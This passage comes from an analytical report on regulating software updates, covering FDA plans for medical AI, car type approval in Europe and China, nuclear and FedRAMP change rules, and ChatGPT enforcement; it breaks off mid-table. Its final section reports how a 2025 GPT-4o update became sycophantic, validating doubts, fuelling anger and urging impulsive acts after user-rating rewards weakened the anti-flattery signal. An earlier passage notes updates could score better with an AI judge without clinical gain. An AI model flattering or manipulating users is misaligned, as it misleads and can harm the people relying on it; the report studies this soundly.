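Related versions tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. The figures rise if the maker learns from the results, because it can keep whatever scored well and build the next candidate on it. After enough rounds, the maker's choices fit the quirks of those patients, even if the model never trained on them. Picking the best of several candidates also inflates its score. If ten candidates each truly catch 41% of IPF patients and their errors are independent, the best would score about 49% on a set with 83 such patients.

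The FDA asks makers to keep test data separate from training data and to block access to the test data during development. This prevents the most direct kind of cheating, but a team that sees only the scores can still cheat more slowly by choosing the version that scores best. Makers may also test again after a failure unrelated to the device's performance, which is sensible if someone loaded the wrong file but still gives them another attempt.

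There are good remedies. The maker can log every attempt and divide the 5% risk of error among them. With ten planned updates, each test would run at 0.5%, and the test set would need nearly twice as many patients for sound versions to remain as likely to pass. An outside body could hold the data and return only "pass" or "fail". The maker could also replace part of the set each year, which would also address the data's age. FDA already wants to know how newer data will complement or replace older data. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) treats a related problem more formally, developing a way to limit false positive decisions by an AI analyst whose procedure keeps changing from one study to the next.

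Wear from reusing the test set is probably a minor concern for Fibresolve so far, since results on it have been published for only two versions. The modern scans from the FDA-required study would make a better test for version 3.

### Thin monitoring after sale

The guidance covers testing before an update in much more detail than monitoring afterwards. FDA "anticipates" that makers will monitor safety and performance, and it may require them to report when a device does not work as intended. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes numerical limits, for example on how far a model's predicted probabilities may drift from actual outcomes, with closer supervision of devices near a limit.

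FDA has strong powers even if the guidance is vague. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the agency's capacity to correct problems as strong because it can order changes and recalls and require surveillance. The Fibresolve study is an example of FDA using such a power.

These powers still depend on someone noticing a problem. If the software returns "Inconclusive" for a patient who is found a year later to have IPF, the doctor has little reason to report a malfunction, because the software missed more than two in five such patients even on the thin-slice scans it is meant for. If the share it catches fell by 15 percentage points, no single doctor could tell, and the drop would be found only if somebody collected the results. The objection therefore seems right for diagnostic software, but weaker for a device whose failures are obvious, such as a pump that stops.

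### Why this may not suit a general-purpose model

A change control plan depends on a narrow intended use. Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one disease, and doctors can eventually establish the right answer. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose AI model, so its developer cannot show that an update keeps it within them. The developer would also find it hard to describe retraining in the plan as a limited number of specific modifications, because retraining may change the model's medical advice, the code it writes and which requests it refuses all at once.

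Testing is also harder when the output is free text and there is no single right answer. Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a judge selected. Otherwise an update may score higher with the judge without performing better clinically.

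FDA has not decided how to handle this. It had authorised no generative AI device as of April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. In August the agency published a discussion paper, announced in FDA (2026), to seek comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. In it, the agency raises the idea of rerunning benchmarks on modified devices and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

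It would also sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that would have to comply, supports this approach but wants it refined. The approach may suit general-purpose models better than a list of permitted changes, because a regulator can ask how independently a system acts before knowing every use.

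If a medical company builds its device on another firm's general-purpose model and the supplier replaces that model, the device changes even though the company has changed nothing. The company's plan can help only if its contract lets it keep the old model until the new one has passed the tests.

Part of the method could still be used. A developer cannot list everything people will do with its model, but it can name some things the model must not do, such as give a novice usable instructions for making a pathogen. For each of these, it could agree on a test and a limit in advance, keep the test questions secret, compare every version with the first as well as the previous one, and hold back any version that fails. Such a plan would not cover harms missing from its list.

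## Cars in Europe and China: approval of software updates

In Europe, a new car model needs permission before it goes on sale, much as Fibresolve needed FDA's. In a process called type approval, a national authority tests the model and checks its documents, and the maker must then build every car to match. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and their parts. A European authority can compare an update with the version it approved, and it has to decide which updates its approval still covers. NHTSA has no approved version to compare with, because makers certify their own cars in the United States.

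### How UN Regulation 156 ties software to an approval

The rules for sorting updates are in *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle standards. The EU has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The software company itemis points out that the regulation covers updates that a workshop installs by cable as well as over-the-air updates.

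Before a carmaker can get a model approved, an authority audits its software update management system, meaning the company's procedures for recording, checking and delivering updates. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The audit covers how the company handles updates in general, so the authority does not have to examine each one.

The maker also gives the approved software an identification number for each regulation that applies to it. In an example from UL, a testing company, the first part of the number refers to UN Regulation 79, the steering rule, and the second part identifies the maker's software. An inspector can read the number from the car through its diagnostic port.

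For each update, the maker must check whether it affects anything the authority approved. It does if it makes an entry in the approval documents wrong, if the original test results no longer describe the car, or if it adds or switches on a function the authority did not assess. In those cases the maker needs an extension of the approval or a new one.

Suppose a maker wants to change how strongly the electric motor helps the driver turn the wheel:

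1. Engineers record the old and new software versions, list the cars that will get the update, and check that it works with each car's hardware and other software.
2. They compare the change with the approval. Regulation 79 limits how much force a driver may need to steer. More or less help from the motor changes that force, so the old measurements no longer describe the car.
3. The maker applies to the authority for an extension. The authority can ask for new tests, and once it agrees, the maker gives the software a new number.
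4. The maker tells owners what the update changes and how long it takes. The car must install it safely, and if the installation fails, return to the old version or to a safe state.
5. The maker keeps the whole record, including its reasoning at step 2, for the authority to inspect.

If the update only corrected a spelling mistake in a steering message, the maker would write down at step 2 why the approval was still valid and send the update without asking anyone for permission.

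As under FDA's older rule, the maker first judges whether its own change matters. As safeguards, an auditor has checked the maker's procedure, and the authority can read the maker's reasoning afterwards. These safeguards do not prevent a bad decision, but they help the authority find one more easily than NHTSA could, since NHTSA had to send Tesla 17 requests to reconstruct what had changed.

Two cars with the same identification number can run different software, because a maker has to change the number only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. The maker must be able to show which versions a number covers, but a crash investigator still has to ask for that list.

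Updating cars already on the road is more complicated, because national registration law governs a car once its owner has registered it. Zastrow (2021), presenting for the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise these laws so that makers could send registered cars updates that affect an approval.

### Rules for driver assistance and automated driving

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems such as Autopilot and FSD. The software has its own identification number, so updates go through the steps above. According to Electrek, carmakers must also report safety-critical incidents and file a performance report at least once a year.

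Cars that drive without supervision need different rules, which UN working groups drafted in early 2026. Makers would have to run an audited safety management system, explain in a written safety case why the car is safe enough, and report on its performance in service. The UN forum for vehicle rules was due to vote on the drafts in June. Under its procedures, a regulation adopted then could not take effect before early 2027. The drafts' software provisions also depend on unfinished work. At an April session, experts were still deciding how identification numbers should apply across the UN regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

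### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

RDW approved FSD Supervised on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads and more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it.

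Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system does not fully comply with Regulation 171. RDW therefore approved it under Article 39 of the EU's type approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology shown to be as safe as the rules require. Such approvals are provisional, and this one was valid only in the Netherlands until other states chose to recognise it or the EU as a whole voted for it.

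RDW has not named the approved version in its public explanations. Readit's *The Netherlands Becomes First European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) gives it as 2026.3.6. Tesla's version names begin with the year and week, so if that report is right, the software dates from about January 2026 and most of the 18 months of testing must have involved earlier versions. RDW says that European and American versions have different functions and names and cannot be compared one to one, so American crash investigations are only indirect evidence about European cars.

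Outsiders cannot check much of this, because RDW treats what makers submit as commercially sensitive. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW replied that it had checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data and had not relied on Tesla alone. When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe".

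### What happened when the software changed

The first big change came after Germany, France and other governments objected to software RDW had approved, which let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Germany offered to support EU approval if Tesla cut the margin to 10% and dropped the name Full Self-Driving. Tesla asked RDW for the changes, and RDW approved them on November 3, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the product is called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

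RDW examined the update and concluded that it would not harm how the system worked or how the car drove. The original approval still covered the car, so RDW did not amend it and informed the nine other EU states that had adopted it by then, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. The decision makes sense because the new software does less than the approved version. However, the approval does not record the change that other governments cared about most, so an investigator who looked only at extensions would miss it.

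On November 16, RDW approved further limits, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026). By then, the EU committee was considering a product that had changed since the Dutch approval. NHTSA has had to do much the same, but in this case the Netherlands had sent the committee a revised list of the changes on November 10.

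| Date in 2026 | Response in other EU states |
|---|---|
| May | Lithuania is the first to recognise the Dutch approval, and Estonia follows |
| By June 12 | Belgium and Denmark have also accepted it |
| November 10 | Finland recognises it after its own assessment |
| By December 2 | Twelve states recognise it, Italy being the latest |
| December 4 | France, long a critic, says it will vote for EU approval |
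| December 15 | Scheduled date of the EU vote |

EU-level approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, so one decision could withdraw the function from every European Tesla that has it. NHTSA has no comparable power over a driver-assistance system because it never granted permission for one.

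### Monitoring after the approval

RDW required Tesla to report once a month instead of once a year. In June it reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. In late November it said that it had not needed to intervene in any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). The November statement is weaker because there may have been incidents in which RDW saw no need to act.

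By the rule of three, 24 million kilometres without an incident puts the rate below about one per 8 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. That limit is useful for judging minor failures, depending on which incidents RDW counts as relevant, but almost useless for judging deaths. There is roughly one death per 200 million kilometres on Dutch roads, so it would take about 600 million kilometres without a death to show that the system is no worse. The fleet covered 24 million kilometres in about ten weeks, and at that pace 600 million would take nearly five years and span dozens of software versions.

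It is less clear who investigates a crash in a country that only recognised the Dutch approval. At an EU working group on July 1, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, would analyse the in-service reports for such countries. RDW answered that it would discuss the situation with the country's authorities, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. ETSC wants such crashes handled like aviation incidents, because a software failure in one car could occur in every car running the same system. That argument is sound, and it is stronger when one authority holds the reports and a dozen others rely on it.

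### China: file every update, recall for defects

China also licenses car models before sale. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology grants the licences, while the State Administration for Market Regulation handles recalls. In 2022 the ministry's vehicle centre began requiring makers to file their over-the-air updates, and it sorted them by what they change:

| What the update changes | What the maker must do |
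|---|---|
| Nothing that affects safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection | File it, then send it |
| Performance in one of those areas | File it with test evidence and, if it alters technical parameters in the model's licence, get the licence changed first |
| Automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under set conditions | Get the ministry's approval |

China's rules resemble UN Regulation 156, but carmakers have to file even harmless updates. A mandatory national standard modelled closely on the UN regulation has applied to new models since January 2026. It has its own requirements for an audited management system and software identification codes.

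A filing requirement alone would not stop a maker from quietly repairing a defect with an update that it does not declare as a recall remedy, as can happen in the United States. Since 2020, China's market regulator has required a maker that fixes a defect over the air to file a recall plan, and to recall the cars again if the update fails or causes a new defect. In February 2025, the regulator and the industry ministry jointly required makers to file with both agencies before sending an update, and barred them from using updates to conceal a defect or avoid responsibility for it. The office that decides on recalls therefore gets a description of each update and can compare it with complaints and crash reports.

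In March 2025 three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a highway shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. In September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because the system might not recognise or warn of hazards in some rare situations, and the remedy was an over-the-air update. China's market regulator counted 19 over-the-air recalls in 2024, covering about 4 million cars, more than a third of all the cars recalled in the country that year. These figures leave out any defects that makers have passed off as improvements, since a maker writes its own filing and can describe a safety fix as smoother braking.

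### What a slower fix costs

People can crash while a good update waits for approval. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a fault causes two crashes a month and an update would halve them. A two-month review then leads to two extra crashes. If one update in ten has a new fault and reviewers catch half of those, review prevents as many crashes as it causes only if the average faulty update would otherwise cause 40 crashes before the maker withdrew it, and few would cause that many. Delaying a new feature that fixes nothing causes no predictable crashes, so even a modest chance of catching a fault can justify a review.

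These numbers are invented. Neither European nor Chinese authorities appear to publish how long extensions take, how many safety fixes have waited for one, or whether makers now ship fewer updates. The 18 months for FSD were a delay to a new function, not to a repair. The speed change suggests that an authority can clear a narrow update fairly quickly, although RDW had a strong reason to hurry before a vote.

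Makers complain less about the paperwork than about losing the freedom to improve a product in use. Claims Journal reports that Tesla paused a trial of its assistance software in China in March 2025 while it sought approval, and did not begin sending the software to some cars there until December 4, 2026. Those 20 months may have denied Chinese drivers some benefit or spared them some crashes, but nobody can tell which without crash rates for each version.

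Less frequent updates would not improve crash statistics much either. Even with quarterly releases, each version in the example would have only six crashes. Regulators would learn mostly from the record of what changed, when and in which cars, and a maker can file that in a day without delaying the fix. Under a filing rule, NHTSA would have had the release date of Tesla's poor-visibility update from the start.

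## Nuclear plants and government cloud services: rules for sorting changes

An American nuclear plant can run for decades on one operating licence while its staff replace pumps, rewrite procedures and rerun safety calculations. A cloud service, which supplies software or computing power over the internet, may change several times a day. The US government knows that both will change when it approves them, so its rules set out which changes need permission. The nuclear rule took its present form in 1999 and has one well-documented failure. The cloud rules date from 2025 and 2026 and give providers much more freedom.

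### Eight reasons to ask first

A reactor operator must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a final safety analysis report. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents that could happen, and the calculations showing that the plant would cope with them. The operator updates it over the plant's life, and it serves as a written safety baseline for judging changes.

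Under a rule called 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change what the report describes without asking, on two conditions. The change must not alter the technical specifications, which are binding operating limits in the licence, and it must not meet any of eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
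- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
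- depart from the calculation methods that support the safety case

Without the last criterion, an operator could appear to gain safety margin just by switching to a calculation method that gives more favorable results. A new method is acceptable if the NRC has approved it for that use, and an adjusted version of the existing method is acceptable if its results are conservative or essentially the same.

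Until 1999, operators had to seek NRC approval before making any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". According to NRC (1999), NRC staff proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases in risk. The commission issued the present criteria in October 1999.

The operator sorts the changes. It first checks that no more specific rule applies, then screens out changes that affect no safety function in the report, and evaluates the rest against the eight criteria. If it makes a change without seeking NRC permission, it must write down why none of the criteria applied. It keeps records of equipment changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. NRC inspectors can check the reasoning against the plant.

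### A change that passes and one that fails

NRC staff count an increase in the consequences of an accident as "minimal" if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated result and the regulatory guideline.

Suppose a plant's safety report calculates that a certain accident would expose someone at the edge of the site to 10 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and the guideline is 25 rem. The gap is 15 rem, and a change may add up to a tenth of that, or 1.5 rem. The plant has to replace a valve that closes in five seconds during the accident, and every extra second the replacement takes to close adds 0.2 rem.

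A valve that closes in 10 seconds raises the dose to 11 rem. If the technical specifications don't set the closing time and the new valve is as reliable as the old one, the operator writes up its reasoning, installs the valve and includes the change in its next periodic report. A cheaper valve that closes in 20 seconds raises the dose to 13 rem, and that increase is twice what is allowed. The operator must then apply for an amendment and wait, or buy the faster valve.

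Some changes affect only the calculation. Comments on draft guidance in the NRC's files give the example of moving a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation when the results always agree within 1%. The difference is smaller than the calculation's margin of error, so the operator needs no approval. Adopting a new fuel design does not count as maintenance, so the operator has to evaluate it under the rule.

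### San Onofre: a replacement that passed the operator's test

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them, so a broken tube lets radioactive water out of the reactor's sealed circuit.

The new generators had more tubes than the old ones, a different kind of tube support, and no central cylinder holding up the plate that anchors the tubes. Edison still concluded that they were a like-for-like replacement and did not seek a licence amendment.

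On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling, and a February inspection found accelerated wear there too, according to a draft order of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report* describes how the flow of steam and water in Unit 3 made tubes vibrate until they struck each other, an effect called fluid elastic instability. Unit 3 had run on its new generators for about a year at most, so a report due every 24 months could easily have reached the NRC after the leak.

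In a petition that June, the environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that replacing the generators without an amendment had broken 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC was already re-examining whether Edison had needed an amendment, according to its letter to the chair of the Senate's environment committee (NRC, 2012).

In 2013, Edison asked for an amendment that would let it run the plant temporarily at 70% of full power. Friends of the Earth objected that the safety report still did not account for the type of vibration that had damaged the tubes. Edison retired both units before the NRC had finished the reviews it needed to decide whether to allow a restart, according to NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*.

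The legal dispute was about whether Edison had sorted the change correctly. A licence amendment would have given the NRC a chance to catch the problem, but it might not have prevented the damage. The operator applies the eight criteria using its own predictions of what a change would do, so an evaluation that predicted no unusual vibration would find no increase in the likelihood of a tube failure. NRC reviewers would probably have started from the same calculations, though they might have asked why generators with so many differences should behave like the old ones.

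The NRC also had trouble checking how Edison sorted its changes. In October 2014 the agency's inspector general reported three problems with its oversight of the 10 CFR 50.59 process at San Onofre, and the NRC considered them in its review of lessons from the event.

Investigators had one advantage over those who study software, because the worn tubes were still there to examine throughout the inspections. An NRC inspection team arrived in March 2012, reported in July and left ten issues unresolved. A follow-up in September covered only nine because, the NRC told Edison, the company had not finished evaluating the tenth, which concerned how the manufacturer had controlled the generators' dimensions.

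### What FedRAMP approves

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has assessed cloud services for US government agencies since 2011, so that each agency does not have to assess a service from scratch. A provider documents how it meets security requirements, such as restricting who can log in and encrypting data. An independent assessor checks whether the provider did what it documented and whether the measures work. The provider puts the results into a certification package, the counterpart of a reactor's safety report, and each agency decides whether to use the service.

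FedRAMP runs an older track, Rev5, and a newer one, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. Both use certification classes, which replaced the "impact levels" of low, moderate and high in May 2026. Providers in Class B and above need an independent assessment every year. For Rev5, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to check a core list of security measures each year and all measures at least every three years. They must also recheck any measure that failed the previous assessment.

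Between assessments, Rev5 providers have traditionally sent monthly security scans and an updated list of unfixed weaknesses. FedRAMP criticised this as little more than periodic scanning, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), providers will instead report every three months on security incidents, weaknesses they have decided to accept, major changes since the last report, and changes planned for at least the next three months. Agencies must read each report and consider whether the service still fits the level of risk they agreed to.

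The baseline is useful only if it is complete. FedRAMP approved GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data, although its reviewers had found in late 2024 that Microsoft had not supplied proper security documentation. They reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. Without proper documentation, nobody can reliably tell whether a later change makes the service less secure than it was when approved.

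### From asking permission to giving notice

FedRAMP's change rules apply to significant changes, meaning those likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Providers used to give 30 days' notice of such a change and request an agency's approval, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that a request took four to 12 months. Its members had an interest in looser rules, but FedRAMP (2025) described the same problem, in which a few overburdened agency security teams delayed features for the whole government.

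Many providers responded by running a separate version for government customers. FedRAMP says these versions were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones, and that they made up nearly all the services it authorised in 2023 and 2024. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House told FedRAMP to let providers make changes without advance approval for each one. In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* proposed doing so, arguing that no single agency should block improvements to a service that other agencies also use.

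The final rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes as follows:

| Class of change | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patches, ordinary code releases | Nothing beyond its normal procedures and records |
| Adaptive | A feature that took weeks to build, a new model in an approved AI service | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
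| Transformative | Moving to another hosting company, training AI on federal customers' data | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

A significant change is adaptive if it is neither routine nor transformative and does not alter the certification class. FedRAMP expects most changes that do not happen regularly to be adaptive.

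In the table's AI examples, the classification of a change depends on what happens to government data. A provider that adds a far more capable model to an approved chatbot can tell agencies afterwards, as long as no new service sees their data. This makes sense for a security programme, but an agency may not learn from the notice whether the new model gives worse advice.

In an emergency, the provider may make even a transformative change before sending the notices. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to delay changes or get them approved in advance.

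Under the standard process, agencies can no longer veto changes. An agency that dislikes a transformative change has about six weeks to raise concerns. If the provider goes ahead anyway, the agency can stop using the service, but that is a weak threat when the service is the agency's email.

### Who checks the provider's sorting

FedRAMP's 2025 draft had stronger checks than the final rules. The draft required an outside assessor to agree before a provider made any transformative change, and to tell FedRAMP if a provider broke the rules. A provider unsure how to classify a change had to choose the most serious class that probably applied.

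FedRAMP's 2026 change rules recommend but do not require an outside review before a transformative change, and only for decisions that need human judgement. Providers must still keep records of how they sorted their changes and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice must explain the classification and name the person who approved the change.

A change that a provider wrongly classifies as routine produces no notice. FedRAMP or an assessor would have to look for it in the records, much as an NRC inspector would have to find the right evaluation in a plant's files. The assessor also has a conflict of interest, because the provider hires and pays it. According to ProPublica, two assessors in the GCC High case recommended the service despite gaps in what they could examine. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, replied that the programme now has stronger oversight.

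A rule that replaces approval with notice relies on people reading the notices. Agencies are the other readers, and their record is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies for *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026). GAO found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems and had not always reviewed what providers sent them. The sample is too small to describe the whole government, and most of the audit took place before the new quarterly reports existed.

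The older approvals may not have been much of a safeguard either. A team with too many requests can hold one for months and then review it for only a few hours. The government then loses little protection by dropping the approval, and improvements arrive sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how often agency reviewers caught a dangerous change, so it is hard to say how much the old process protected anyone.

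It is also too early to judge the new notification process. FedRAMP opened it to all Rev5 providers in February 2026, and *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) set a goal of having most of them adopt it by the end of the year. The process becomes mandatory on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June for Rev5 services. There appear to be no public figures on how often providers choose the wrong class, or on whether security incidents have become more or less common under the new process. FedRAMP has cut its final review of new services to under 30 days, but by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog, so the faster reviews are not evidence about how well notification works.

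FedRAMP does enforce duties that are easy to test. In July 2026 it contacted every certified service to check that someone was answering security messages. It reported that 652 services responded and 10 did not, and it began steps that could lead to revoking those 10 certifications. Testing whether a provider has sorted a year's changes honestly is harder, because it takes an expert who understands the system.

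### How small changes add up

The NRC's 10% allowance applies to the gap that remains after earlier changes. Under 10 CFR 50.59, each change the operator has already made becomes part of the baseline for the next one. This keeps the operator from judging a new valve against a pump it removed last year, but it also renews the allowance every time. If the plant with a calculated dose of 10 rem uses its full allowance at each change, the gap shrinks by a tenth each time, and after *n* changes the dose is 25 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ:

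| Changes made without permission | Calculated dose (rem) | Remaining gap (rem) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 23.2 | 1.8 |

The dose never reaches 25, but ten changes use up about two thirds of the original margin. A single change that raised the dose from 10 to 19.8 would use more than six times the allowance and need an amendment. The worst case is unlikely, since few changes would use the whole allowance for the same accident, and the NRC's review guideline for that accident may set a lower ceiling. Still, advisers told the NRC that the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified and asked for more explanation of how to manage incremental changes.

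A running total would fix this. If the plant also had to compare each change with its original dose, as FDA recommends for medical AI, it could add a total of 1.5 rem before needing the NRC's approval. An operator that needed more could still apply for an amendment, and the NRC could then set a new starting point.

Cloud changes are harder to add up because security has no single number like a radiation dose. A provider could also split a transformative change into several adaptive ones and send each notice after the work instead of six weeks before it. Providers must keep 12 months of notices available, so an agency could spot the pattern if it read them together.

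Providers don't notify anyone of routine changes, however many they make. The main protection against the combined effect of these changes is the independent assessment, which tests the service as it is that day. On the Rev5 track, some security measures can go three years between assessments, and a provider that releases code every week would make about 156 releases in that time. FedRAMP recommends assessing every measure every year, which would cut that to about 52 releases between assessments.

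## ChatGPT: investigations that outlasted the versions they examined

No authority approved ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times since. The regulators and prosecutors who investigated ChatGPT have therefore spent much of their time on versions that were no longer available.

### Italy examines one day in 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order restricting OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy, and OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT there.

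The Garante's concerns went beyond the bug. OpenAI had trained its models on personal data from the web without telling the people concerned, ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, and nothing kept young children from using it. On April 11 the Garante agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI carried out nine measures, seven of them by April 30. The measures included a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to having one's data used in training, and an age check at sign-up. OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had completed the seven due by April 30, and ChatGPT returned to Italy, as described in IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

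The formal case took much longer. The Garante sent two rounds of questions in 2023, brought charges in January 2024 and decided on November 2, 2024, though it didn't announce the decision until December. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) limits the main review to OpenAI's practices as of March 30, 2023, the day of the emergency order and 583 days before the decision. When the order was issued, the free service ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid one on GPT-4, and the privacy policy under review was the March 14 version.

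Fixing the date kept the case manageable, because nothing OpenAI released later could change the facts. The Garante still counted OpenAI's improvements in the company's favour when it set the fine. But it gave no credit for the short duration of the violations, about four months, because they had ended only when it stepped in.

| Charge | When it happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal ground chosen before training, poor privacy information, no age checks | November 30, 2022 to March 30, 2023 | €9 million |
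| Not reporting the bug to the Garante | March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Not running a public information campaign as ordered | May 15, 2023 | €5.68 million |
| False statements about real people | Still going on in February 2024 | Passed to Ireland's regulator |

The €15 million total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023. OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a mass consumer service. It also argued that neither Italian nor EU law required age verification. The company called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

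The Garante gave up the last charge in the table, the only one about what the model itself wrote, partly because OpenAI kept updating its models. OpenAI had told the Garante that its models and their accuracy safeguards were in continuous development. The Garante concluded that the violation was continuing too, and by then Ireland had become responsible for continuing violations, so the charge moved there.

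### Why the court annulled the fine

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI formed an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the Garante's emergency order. Ireland's regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base only on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante brought its charges.

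The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed in its judgment of March 18, 2026, holding that a pending case must move to the lead regulator if the company gains a European base before the final decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, a judge would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority had the power to handle them.

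The court annulled the fine and the order for a new information campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court left this question open, according to PPC Land. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only one of its kind in Europe. Ireland's regulator appears to have published no decision on the accuracy charge.

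The Italian case failed because of a change in OpenAI's corporate structure, not in its software. The decision would have survived this objection if the Garante had finished within 11 months of its emergency order. Under the judgment, national regulators can still take provisional measures when people need urgent protection. The Garante's use of that power in the first month gave Italian users nearly all the benefit they got from the case.

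### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it had launched in ChatGPT the previous May. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. FDA asks makers of medical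 AI to assess planned changes together because of such combined effects.

The update passed OpenAI's tests. It generally scored well on standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison was a weak check because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

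Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but the test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update. It later called launching it the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT users got |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Old or updated GPT-4o, as the rollout spread |
| April 25–27 | Updated GPT-4o |
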